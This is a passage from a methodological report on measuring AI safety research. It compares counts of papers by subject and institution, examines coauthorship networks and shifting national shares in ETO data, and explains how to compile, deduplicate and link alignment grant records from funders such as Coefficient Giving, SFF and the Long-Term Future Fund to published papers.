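| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
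| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 (2%) | 11 (1%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control | 9 (under 1%) | 2 (under 1%) |

Alignment training means training a model to behave as intended. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults, and adversarial robustness means withstanding inputs designed to make it fail. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Agent foundations is mathematical work on idealised agents, and control means limiting the damage a model could do even if it had harmful goals.

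Red-teaming and robustness together make up 25% of safety papers in both counts, but how papers are divided between the two subjects depends on the classifier.

Only 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) concern control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. They point out that these dangers feature most in the public case for safety research. The figures show how little of this work reaches the main programmes of the leading conferences. Much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts, which neither count includes, so a funder should not conclude that almost nobody works on these dangers.

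Changes in a subject's share of papers can mislead when the whole field is growing this fast. Agent foundations fell from 18% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers in 2020 (six of 34) to 0.6% in 2025 (about eight of 1,282). Silva and Oduro describe the subject as having almost disappeared, but researchers published about as many papers on it in 2025 as in 2020.

An arXiv search for reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods found 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Many of the later papers may be about improving commercial chatbots, so counting them all as alignment research could exaggerate how much effort goes into the field's unsolved problems.

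For their 2022 map of AI safety research, CSET's analysts started with 42 groups of papers in which at least 5% used a safety keyword, then narrowed them to eight by reading titles and abstracts. Robustness accounted for 6,154 papers, interpretability for 5,004, and reward learning, in which a system infers what people want, for 4,039. Reward learning is the closest of the three to alignment, but CSET thought much of it aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users.

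CSET estimated that the share of papers about safety ranged from 62% to 96% across the groups, which implies about 12,700 relevant papers out of 15,197. The groups could not serve as the start of a time series, because new papers create new citation links that can change the groups. A major update had already changed them before CSET published its report.

### Companies and universities

Institutions rank differently depending on what the analyst counts. In ETO's table of companies, Google leads with 363 articles, followed by Microsoft with 326 and IBM with 241. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, is eighth with 93, and Baidu is tenth with 76. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. In the three-conference count, Google DeepMind had an author on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

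The AI companies have an even larger lead in citations. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. Safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'.

Those citation totals can depend on a single record. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be missing from the data, which contains only an earlier version with no citations. Strauss and colleagues credit all of OpenAI's generative AI research with 17,709 citations, so including that paper would raise the company's total by nearly three quarters. An analyst should check the most-cited papers by hand before comparing institutions by citation totals.

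Strauss and colleagues were mainly concerned with what happens after companies release their models. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion, and none studied addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. They found these papers with keywords, so they probably missed some. Still, Silva and Oduro found a similar gap by a different method. Fewer than 1% of the safety papers they examined used evidence from deployed systems, while 94% relied on automated measurements.

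Strauss and colleagues also saw a fall in published generative AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. The fall is consistent with both reports of tighter publication rules at the company and gaps in OpenAlex, which are worst for recent papers. The study's data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

Much of the growth at the conferences has come from outside the established safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of known safety groups. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available had such a link, or 16%. The list may leave out new groups, and the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the fall in the share of linked papers. Either many more researchers have taken up safety problems, or more of them describe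 their existing work in safety terms.

### Who connects the field

*What holds AI safety together?* examines how these institutions are connected. The team started from landmark papers, followed discussions on forums and social media, searched for work by prominent researchers, and checked their list against four expert reading lists. They then linked every pair of coauthors.

More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network. Fewer than 10% have several affiliations across their papers, but they make up over 60% of the top quarter for betweenness centrality, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Many of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities held the most central positions. The compilers conclude that the field is more a "trading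 zone", where different kinds of institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing power, than a unified discipline.

The method partly explains the finding about multiple affiliations. Someone with only one paper in the collection is unlikely to show a second affiliation. They also rarely connect separate groups, because all their co-authors are already linked by that paper. People with several papers are more likely to score highly on both measures, whether or not changing jobs made them better connected. A fairer test would compare people with the same number of papers.

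The weighting also reduces the advantage of large teams without removing it. On a paper with *n* authors, each pair gets a link of strength 1/√(*n* − 1), so that papers with long author lists do not dominate. Each author on a two-person paper has one link of strength 1, while each author on a 101-person paper has 100 links of strength 0.1, or 10 in total.

Readers mostly objected to the choice of papers. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research fellowship programme MATS, noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. He suspected that adding the lists kept by similar programmes would bring in 400 to 500 papers, many of them missing from the original 200. Fellowships use mentors from universities and companies, and fellows may list the university where they are studying as their affiliation. Work done through a fellowship can therefore look like university research, which might explain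 why universities seem so central.

The compilers accepted that this was possible and said they would check. It can matter a lot. When the three-conference count credited fellowship papers to the programme that hosted them and gave each paper one lead organisation, MATS came first with 48 papers, ahead of the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

Another reader suggested using citations, noting that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has about 5,000 citing papers. The compilers replied that they were studying collaboration, not influence, and that co-authorship is easier to interpret because people cite papers for many reasons. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't solve the selection problem, which is that a list built around famous papers and prominent researchers will tend to produce a well-connected network.

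Roytburg and Miller's much larger network supports the idea that the field depends on a few people for its connections, at least those between safety and ethics. They excluded anyone with only one paper, which was 78% of authors. When they removed the 300 best-connected of the remaining 4,564, the share of collaborations within safety or within ethics rose from 83% to 90%.

### The falling American share in ETO's data

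In three successive releases of ETO's data, the American share of safety research fell from 40% to 30% to 21%. This may not mean the United States is losing its lead, because each release covers a different period and ETO rebuilt its method for linking papers to institutions between the first and last releases.

The table compares the published figures with estimates of what the current data would have shown for the earlier periods. According to the latest release, American output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024 and Chinese output grew 365%. The estimates assume each country grew at a steady yearly rate and extend that rate back to 2017.

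| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety articles | 30,000 | 45,000 | 56,000 |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| American share of the most-cited tenth | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| American articles, published figures | 12,000 | 13,500 | 11,829 |
| American articles, estimated from current data | 9,700 | 10,700 | 11,829 |
| Chinese articles, published figures | 3,600 | 5,400 | 6,772 |
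| Chinese articles, estimated from current data | 3,700 | 5,000 | 6,772 |

The change of period cannot by itself explain the latest fall in the American count. Moving from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 replaces 2018 with 2024, and American researchers published more in 2024 than in 2018. The count should therefore have risen by about 1,100, but it fell by about 1,700.

The most likely reason is the rebuilt affiliation data, which lowered some national counts. For both earlier periods, the published American count is about a quarter higher than the estimate, while the published Chinese count is close to its estimate, so the corrections seem to have removed mainly American articles. Removing Web of Science probably mattered less, because ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions, and an even loss lowers counts without changing shares.

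If the American count had followed its expected path, the share for 2019–2024 would have been about 26%. By that estimate, four points of the nine-point fall came from the new period and about five from the revision. If the revision is applied first, three points came from the new period and six from the revision. Both estimates are rough because they assume that the revision left the worldwide total unchanged.

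The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, has a different pattern. The American count rose by 1,500, but the total rose by 15,000. Chinese and European authors account for at most 4,200 of the increase, which leaves at least 9,300 articles from other countries or with no recorded country. ETO includes articles without a country in its total, so each one lowers every country's share.

ETO probably has no country listed for many articles. The ten leading countries in the current table account for at most 57% of articles. No other country can have more than Japan's 931, so at least 26 more countries would need to match Japan to account for the rest. Missing country data is a much more likely explanation. According to ETO's documentation, 28% of the distinct organisations in the corpus have no country listed.

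An increase in obscure articles with no country listed would not fully explain the fall in the American share. It should have affected the most-cited tenth of articles less, but the American share there fell by almost the same proportion, from 58% to 30%.

Some of the US decline relative to China is real, because it also appears within the current release, which uses the same method for every year. The growth rates in that release imply that Americans wrote about 3.3 times as many safety articles as Chinese authors in 2019 and only 1.2 times as many in 2024. These ratios assume steady growth, and ETO leaves out most research published only in Chinese.

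Google's position is harder to explain. In the release for 2017–2022, it led only among highly cited articles. It led the full list for 2018–2023, but is seventh for 2019–2024, with 363 articles against 646 for the new leader, Carnegie Mellon University. The last two releases differ by only one year out of six, which could hardly open a gap that wide, so the rebuilt affiliations probably played a part. Perhaps ETO used to count DeepMind's papers under Google and now counts them separately. Google may also have published less. Nobody outside ETO can tell how much each change contributed without yearly counts under both methods.

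Analysts can use ETO's dataset on cross-border research, which covers AI safety, to compare countries within a single release. The dataset marks years with materially incomplete data, so analysts can leave those years out of the trend.

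## Grant databases and other records of funding

No single source shows how much money goes into alignment research. Philanthropic funders publish lists of grants, governments publish awards and budgets, and companies disclose very little about spending on their own researchers. An analyst has to combine these records while keeping the different kinds of funding distinct.

The easiest starting point is Trace, a database run by Manifund, an online platform for funding projects. *Announcing Trace* reports that it covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants since 2003, all free to download. Manifund says AI assigned most of the cause labels. The database also includes estimates for funders that do not report their giving, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a multi-donor fund for urgent projects. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Trace itemises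 only 9% of AISTOF's estimated $47 million. Trace marks such estimates, so an analyst can remove them before calculating totals.

### What each source contains

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Each of its funds has its own grants database. An older entry, such as Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, has separate fields for the focus area, recipient, amount and award date, but gives the grant's two-year length only in the description. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that staff wrote these descriptions for most grants until mid-2025. The length of newer grants may therefore be harder to find.

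The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs rounds in which evaluators recommend grants to donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF publishes the recommendations from each round, but assigning the rounds to calendar years is hard. SFF's homepage shows giving of $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024, a rise of 24%. A dataset compiled from SFF's announcements, by the person who ran the arXiv keyword search described earlier, shows $42.3 million and $24.0 million for those years, a fall of 43%. The figures may differ because one source counts grants in the year of the round and the other in the year of payment.

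The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and new projects until it closed in August 2026. According to *EA Funds has a public grants database*, the database lists the fund, recipient, amount and a project summary for each grant, but covers only public grants. It shows $1.2 million in LTFF grants for 2025, down from $5–6 million a year through 2024. Some recent grants are probably missing, since the database lists $0.69 million for 2026 while the fund's payout chart shows $1.52 million.

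Manifund publishes every project and donation on its platform. It also gives AI safety experts budgets of at least $100,000 each to distribute as they choose, according to *Manifund 2025 Regrants*. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made 27 AI safety grants totaling $10 million in 2025, but had announced no awards from its three 2026 calls by November.

Government research councils keep fuller records. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and UK Research and Innovation both offer searchable databases with award numbers, institutions, lead researchers, start and end dates, and abstracts. Neither has a category for alignment, so the analyst needs a classifier to find relevant grants, as with papers. For two other British bodies, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funding datasets mostly list programme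 budgets, with no breakdown by recipient.

General foundations also fund some AI safety work, but their grant categories can hide it. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists two grants, totalling $450,000, for dialogues between scientists on AI risks. Packard filed one under "Special Initiatives" and the other under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A search of the purpose field for "AI" would find both. The same grant may also appear in several places. According to its *Grants* page, the Hewlett Foundation shares its records through its own database, an international aid register and Candid, which collects data on foundations.

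US nonprofits report their income and many of their grants to the tax authority each year on Form 990. These filings can reveal grants that a funder never announced, but they can arrive almost eleven months after the financial year ends. They may also name an unexpected funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, the organisation that employs most of Coefficient's staff generally does not pay grants itself but recommends them to partners such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The filing for such a grant will name the partner, so an analyst who merges filings with Coefficient's own database could count the same grant twice.

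### A layout for grant records

Each record should describe one grant. The example below comes from Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*, a page that republishes a Coefficient record.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | The organisation that chose the grant, plus the payer if different | Open Philanthropy |
| Recipient | The legal name and any variants | Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator |
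| Amount | The sum in the original currency | 845,790 |
| Currency | The currency and the conversion rate | Pounds, at about $1.23 |
| Date awarded | The month of the decision | January 2025 |
| Period | The start and end of the work | Not stated |
| Purpose | A named project or general support | Training engineers for alignment work |
| Source | The page and the date the analyst saved it | Longterm Wiki, with date |
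| Status | Pledged, awarded or paid | Awarded |

Keeping the original currency lets others redo the conversion. The funder valued this grant at about $1,037,000. The compiler of the SFF figures used a flat rate of $1.25 to the pound, which would make the grant worth about $20,000 more. The funder also revised the amount in May 2025, so the analyst should save the old value with its date.

Two more fields help prevent double counting: an identifier for the grant and the identifier of any larger grant that the money came from.

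### Counting the same money twice

The dataset that includes the SFF figures has two series for Open Philanthropy. The individual grants total $176.8 million, and the annual spending figures total $304.5 million. Their sum, $481.3 million, counts many grants twice because the annual figures already include them. The compiler avoids this double counting by using only one series for each funder.

Comparing the two series can still reveal errors. For the LTFF, the dataset has $6.4 million in individual payouts but only $3.6 million in annual totals. Individual payouts cannot add up to more than the total, so at least one series is wrong. Both are probably far too low for a fund that gave $5–6 million a year.

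Regranting causes a different kind of double counting. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy gave the research organisation FAR AI $12 million to fund other people's technical safety research, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. If FAR AI passes on all of it and an analyst counts both sets of grants, the total will be $24 million. The analyst should count only the original $12 million when measuring how much money entered the field, and only FAR AI's grants when identifying who received it for research.

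The same problem arises when funders pool their money. NSF's $20 million programme on safe learning systems overlaps with $5 million from Open Philanthropy. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their individual contributions are not public. The dataset lists $159 million for UK AISI, which matches the institute's £100 million budget plus the entire fund. The dataset flags the overlap, but anyone who copies the total will count some private money as government spending.

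### Pledges, awards and payments

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 shows why grant records need a status field to distinguish pledged money from paid money. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, supported AI safety along with other causes. The dataset compares the fund's "launch pledge" of about $160 million with the $18.7 million it treats as paid.

However, the $160 million is the amount the Future Fund had awarded across all its causes by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022), rather than a launch pledge. *Announcing the Future Fund* promised at least $100 million in 2022 and possibly up to $1 billion. The awards included $10 million to HelixNano, a biotechnology startup. The $18.7 million covers only AI safety grants with named recipients, so most of the apparent gap could be money for other causes.

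A fairer comparison uses AI safety alone, for which the dataset gives an estimate of about $32 million in awards, including those without named recipients. We don't know how much of this was paid. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund's staff resigned when FTX collapsed and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Some recipients also had to return money. An analyst should label the $18.7 million "awarded" unless a recipient's accounts confirm the payments.

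The gap between money announced and money paid varies by funder. Coefficient eventually funds more than 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. SFF withdrew one recommendation in October 2026, days after announcing it, but had already paid the recipient a smaller grant. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund believes this funding never materialised.

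Budget figures need the same caution. The dataset attributes $339 million to governments, and about $255 million of that comes from the stated budgets of British, Canadian and Australian programmes. Its compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may be true, but a budget also pays for an institute's own staff, and the Canadian money covers five years.

Even a reliable grant may be paid in a different year from its approval. In 2024, Coefficient's median time from formal approval to payment was 22 days for most US nonprofits and 76 days for universities abroad. A grant approved in December for a British university would typically arrive the following year.

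### Grants that cover several years

Many large grants pay for several years of work. In 2025 Coefficient awarded BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, $25.6 million in general support for three years. If the grant began on 1 July 2025, the analyst could record it in two ways:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the year of the award | $25.6M | $0 | $0 | $0 | $25.6M |
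| Spread evenly by month | $4.3M | $8.5M | $8.5M | $4.3M | $25.6M |

Recording the whole grant in 2025 makes funding appear to jump and then vanish, even though BlueDot can spend the money steadily. Spreading the grant evenly over its term is better for comparing funding with research activity. If the payment schedule is public, the analyst can also track cash payments over time.

Grant money planned for later years may never arrive. The news organisation ProPublica had a grant from Building a Stronger Future, a foundation of the family behind FTX. After FTX collapsed, ProPublica learned that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. An analyst who had spread the grant evenly over several years would have needed to remove those payments.

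The choice between counting a multi-year grant in full when it is committed and spreading it over its term matters more as grants get larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports more than $70 million over two years for the laboratory Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Together, these grants add at least $138 million to the 2026 total if counted in full, but about $58 million if spread evenly over their terms. Part of the rise in Coefficient's commitments, from $351 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, may therefore be money for later years.

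### Grants that are missing

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving publishes the vast majority of its grants, usually within a few months. It sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first, and in rare cases it keeps a grant private to protect the recipient's safety or work. It also prefers recipients to wait for payment before discussing a grant publicly.

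These delays can leave very large sums out of the records. By November 2026 the two Coefficient funds that Manifund tracks had listed $286.9 million for the year. They did not yet include the grant to Redwood, $160 million for the new alignment research organisation Resolution, or $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Adding these three raises the total by at least 84%. An analyst using only the database would conclude that spending in 2026 was running below 2025, when Coefficient expected its spending to more than double.

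Figures for earlier years can change too. The first version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 184 grants for 2025 in Coefficient's main AI fund, and the November version counted 189. The 2025 total for Coefficient's other relevant fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, presumably because staff changed some dates or categories. Every funding total therefore needs a snapshot date, as with publication databases.

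Other grants may never become public. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, sends reports on its private funds only to donors so that it can support confidential projects, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Inside Philanthropy has found that billionaires differ widely in how much they disclose about their giving, and that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, is among the most open. Public data will therefore tend to overstate the share of funding that comes from the funders that disclose the most.

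Recipients' announcements can expose gaps in grant databases. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and others. Longterm Wiki's page on the regranting award lists only one grant to FAR.AI from that year, for $919,000. Late publication, private grants and variant spellings of the recipient's name could contribute to the difference. An analyst could ask FAR.AI for a list of amounts and dates.

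### Why two datasets disagree about Open Philanthropy

The dataset with $176.8 million in individual Open Philanthropy grants covers all years to mid-2026. Manifund's bulletin lists $409.3 million in 232 public grants for 2025 alone, so its total for one year appears to be more than twice the dataset's total for the funder's entire history. An earlier version of the bulletin listed about $400 million in 226 grants.

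The main reason is coverage. The dataset has only 79 entries for all funders, some of them annual totals or budgets, because its compiler collected notable events rather than every grant. Two of the largest Open Philanthropy grants it describes, $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million for CSET in 2019, would make up almost half of the $176.8 million. By contrast, the bulletin adds up every public grant in two funds.

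The bulletin's scope is also wide, since it counts $324.3 million from a fund dedicated to AI and $85.0 million from one that supports work on global catastrophic risks in general. Even without the second fund, the 2025 figure would be well above the dataset's total for all years.

Real growth accounts for some of the rest. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, though counting multi-year grants in full makes the 2025 figure larger. The 2024 figure alone nearly equals the dataset's total for all years, which confirms that the dataset is missing most of the money.

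Figures for a single year differ in similar ways. For 2024, the dataset's compiler found about $28 million for technical safety in Open Philanthropy's grants database, while the organisation itself put the figure at about $50 million. The $168 million also includes security and fieldbuilding, such as training programmes. An estimate on Longterm Wiki puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $336 million for 2017–2024, but the site's automated checker could not confirm it from the cited source.

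To explain such a gap, an analyst should choose one year, match the two lists by recipient, amount and date, and label each unmatched grant as outside one list's scope, too recent, or simply missing. Until someone has done this, a trend should not take some years from one list and the rest from the other.

### What companies spend

Grant databases omit the money AI companies spend on their own alignment research, because no grant is involved. This spending may be one of the field's largest sources of funding. It goes to salaries and computing power, which company accounts rarely separate from other research spending.

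Little is public about the amounts. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but gave no dollar figure and disbanded the team ten months later.

An analyst can roughly estimate a company's spending on alignment research from staff numbers, where these are known. The hypothetical company in the section on unpublished research has 60 alignment researchers. If each costs $500,000 to $2 million a year, including computing power, the company spends $30 million to $120 million a year. This range is too wide to add to a table of grants, but it shows that a few companies could together spend as much as all the philanthropic funders except Coefficient.

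Companies also give some money to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund distributed $9.2 million in two rounds in 2024 and 2025. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. An analyst should list the computing power separately from cash, because its value depends on the price NVIDIA sets for its own product.

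Venture capital also needs its own column. The dataset includes $268.5 million invested in five safety and security startups. Investors expect a return on this money, and much of it may pay for sales and product development.

### Funder concentration

If most of a field's money comes from one source, a single decision can stop a great deal of research. Economists measure this kind of dependence by squaring each participant's share and adding the results:

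*C* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Here *s*₁ is the first funder's share of the total, and so on for all *n* funders. If one funder provides everything, *C* is 1. If ten funders give equal amounts, *C* is 0.1. Dividing 1 by *C* gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

Using the bulletin's figures for 2025:

| Funder | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
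| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72.2% | 0.522 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 10.6% | 0.011 |
| SFF | $35M | 6.2% | 0.004 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5.3% | 0.003 |
| AISTOF | $15M | 2.6% | 0.001 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 1.8% | Under 0.001 |
| Manifund | $6M | 1.1% | Under 0.001 |
| LTFF | $1.2M | 0.2% | Under 0.001 |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **100%** | **0.54** |

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that funds work on AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems. The table includes some estimates and counts a little money twice, because AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, but neither changes the result much. A concentration of 0.54 is equivalent to having fewer than two funders of equal size. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead of the bulletin's would lower the concentration to 0.50.

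Adding other kinds of money can change the picture completely. UK AISI has an annual budget of about £50 million, or $62.5 million at $1.25 to the pound. The company figures below are invented:

| Funders included | Total | Concentration | Equal funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight philanthropic funders | $566M | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Those eight and UK AISI | $629M | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Those nine and three companies spending $100M each | $929M | 0.24 | 4.2 |
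| Those nine and one company spending $1.5B | $2,129M | 0.54 | 1.9 |

Counting the internal budgets of three medium-sized companies would make the field look much less dependent on one source, whereas counting that of one very large company would make funding look as concentrated as before, with the company replacing Coefficient as the dominant funder. Claims about concentration should therefore specify which money they cover. The philanthropic figure is probably the most relevant for researchers at independent organisations, because they cannot apply for money from a company's internal budget.

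Mixing forecasts with payments would also create a false trend. The bulletin's expected figures for 2026 give a concentration of 0.33, which looks like a sharp improvement on 2025. Excluding the $250 million the bulletin expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of AI grants by November, raises the figure to 0.42. The remaining forecasts also count some money twice, because several funders contribute to one another's programmes.

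The analyst also has to decide whether to count funding by the organisation that chooses the grants or by the person who provides the money. Moskovitz supplies much of Coefficient's funding and also $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. Counting by donor would attribute that $29 million to him instead of SFF. Coefficient also directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. An analyst can count by organisation to measure the field's exposure to one team's change of priorities, or by donor to measure its exposure to the loss of one fortune, as happened to the Future Fund's recipients when FTX collapsed.

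## Linking grants to papers

To find out what a grant produced, an analyst must link it to the papers it paid for. The evidence can come from funding acknowledgements in papers, grant numbers in databases, or the recipient's later work. All three work best for grants from large government agencies and less well for alignment research, where much of the money comes from a few private funders and often goes to an organisation as a whole.

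### Funding acknowledgements

A funding acknowledgement is the statement in a paper that names who paid for the work. An analyst extracts this statement from the full text, picks out the organisations' names, matches each name to one funder, and records every pairing of paper and funder.

Rare funder names are the hardest to match. Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, collected 7.4 million different funder names from Web of Science and matched 1.9 million of them to known organisations. The matched names accounted for 72% of all mentions. They matched nearly every name that appeared at least 1,000 times but failed to match 74% of those that appeared only a few times. *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (2023) discarded 3.1 million names that appeared only once, on the grounds that most were misspellings, negligible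 funders or not funders at all. A small alignment funder could easily be missing from either study's data.

Acronyms cause many false matches. "FLI" can mean the Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research, or the Friedrich Loeffler Institute, which studies animal diseases in Germany. In a corpus of only alignment papers, a more likely mistake is to record a grant when a paper only thanks someone at Open Philanthropy for comments on a draft.

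Links between grants and papers are commonly missed when a funder has several names. Authors may thank Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving for what is largely the same money. OpenAlex's *Opening your research funding data* advises funders to list every current and former name in the public Research Organization Registry (ROR). Alignment research has few large funders, so an analyst can compile their names by hand.

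The three-conference count of safety papers described earlier includes an acknowledgement search. Its compilers searched the first page and acknowledgements of about 2,300 papers for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then classified each hit as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed link. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

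The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. It may have missed a larger share of funders, because it covered only the first part of the acknowledgements. Governments, universities and companies outside the list may have funded the other 1,700 papers.

### Grant numbers

A grant number identifies both the award and its funder. The funder publishes a list of its grants, and a database copies the list. A program then looks for each number in papers' records or texts, checks that the paper also names the right funder, and links the grant to the paper.

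OpenAlex introduced a separate record type for awards in early 2026. According to OpenAlex's *Awards*, a record can include the grant's title, amount (in the original currency), dates, lead researcher and recipient institution, along with the works it funded. The new records replaced an older "grants" field, so code that still requests that field needs updating.

In *After Researchfish*, Harrison and Demes count more than 16 million awards from roughly 30,000 funders, with over half linked to at least one output. A grant number can be used to find much more detail about the funding. For example, a database of mammal species listed only NSF and grant 1441737 as its funding. OpenAlex used NSF's records to add the project's title, lead researcher, dates and value of $1,130,504.

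Checking the funder's name matters because two funders can use the same short grant number, such as "2024-017". Even a correct number can link a paper to a grant that had little to do with it if researchers list every grant they hold.

Most papers have no grant number to match. OpenAlex has both a funder and a grant number for about 15% of journal articles from 2025, up from 6% for 2015. The problem is worse for grants from alignment philanthropies. For example, Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* gives the recipient, date, amount and purpose of a $737,000 grant, but no number for the researchers to cite.

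### How complete OpenAlex's funding data are

OpenAlex used to take its funding data from Crossref, which depends on what publishers submit. It now also collects grant lists from funders and searches full texts for funders' names. In *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, Kramer and de Jonge (2026) tested the expanded data on 5,004 papers funded by the Dutch Research Council. In *Open funding metadata*, Kramer (2026) checked the same papers in OpenAIRE, an open European database that links research to funded projects.

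| Database | Papers with any funding information |
|---|---|
| OpenAIRE | 61% |
| Crossref | 67% |
| OpenAlex | 78% |
| Scopus | 78% |
| Dimensions | 81% |
| Web of Science | 83% |

The OpenAlex and OpenAIRE figures are from early 2026, while the others come from a 2022 study and may have improved since. OpenAlex had funding information for 832 papers that lacked it in Crossref, but had none for 224 papers that did have it in Crossref. OpenAIRE has lower coverage partly because it links papers to projects, so it can miss a paper that names a funder but no project.

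These percentages show only whether a database lists some funder, not whether it lists the right ones. Dalsgaard and colleagues checked that by reading the acknowledgements in 100 papers. Of the funders OpenAlex listed, 95% were correct, but it listed only 64% of the funders the papers named (its recall). The check used data from September 2025, before OpenAlex began searching full texts, so recall has probably risen. But the sample included only papers with at least one funder on record, which overstates recall.

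The full-text search may add few grant links for alignment papers. In the Dutch sample, OpenAlex had processed 78% of the papers that were free to read on publishers' websites, but only 7% of those that were free only in a repository. Many alignment papers are on arXiv, which is a repository. An analyst should therefore download the arXiv texts and search their acknowledgements directly.

Few alignment funders supply grant lists. Kramer's lists of the funders whose records OpenAlex collected directly in March 2026 include NSF and UK Research and Innovation, but not Coefficient Giving, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Future of Life Institute, or Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAlex has added many sources since then, so each name is worth checking again.

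A funder can still appear in OpenAlex through a paper's acknowledgements, but OpenAlex's *Funders* warns that small funders may be missing and that one funder may have two records. OpenAlex also does not connect funders to their parent bodies, so a search for UK Research and Innovation could miss papers whose acknowledgements name only one of its research councils.

### Matching recipients to their later papers

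If a paper has no usable acknowledgement or number, an analyst can work forwards from the grant:

1. Find the recipient's author or institution identifier in OpenAlex.
2. List the papers that appeared within a fixed period after the award.
3. Keep those that fit the grant's purpose.
4. Ask the recipient to confirm the list.

Matching grants to papers by institution and topic alone produces false matches when an institution has several grants on the same topic. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records a grant of $116,072 for one postdoctoral researcher. Open Philanthropy also gave the university $1,095,017 for David Bau's research on interpreting language models, and NSF gave it $9 million for a platform that lets researchers examine their internal computations. This method would credit every interpretability paper from the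 university to all three grants.

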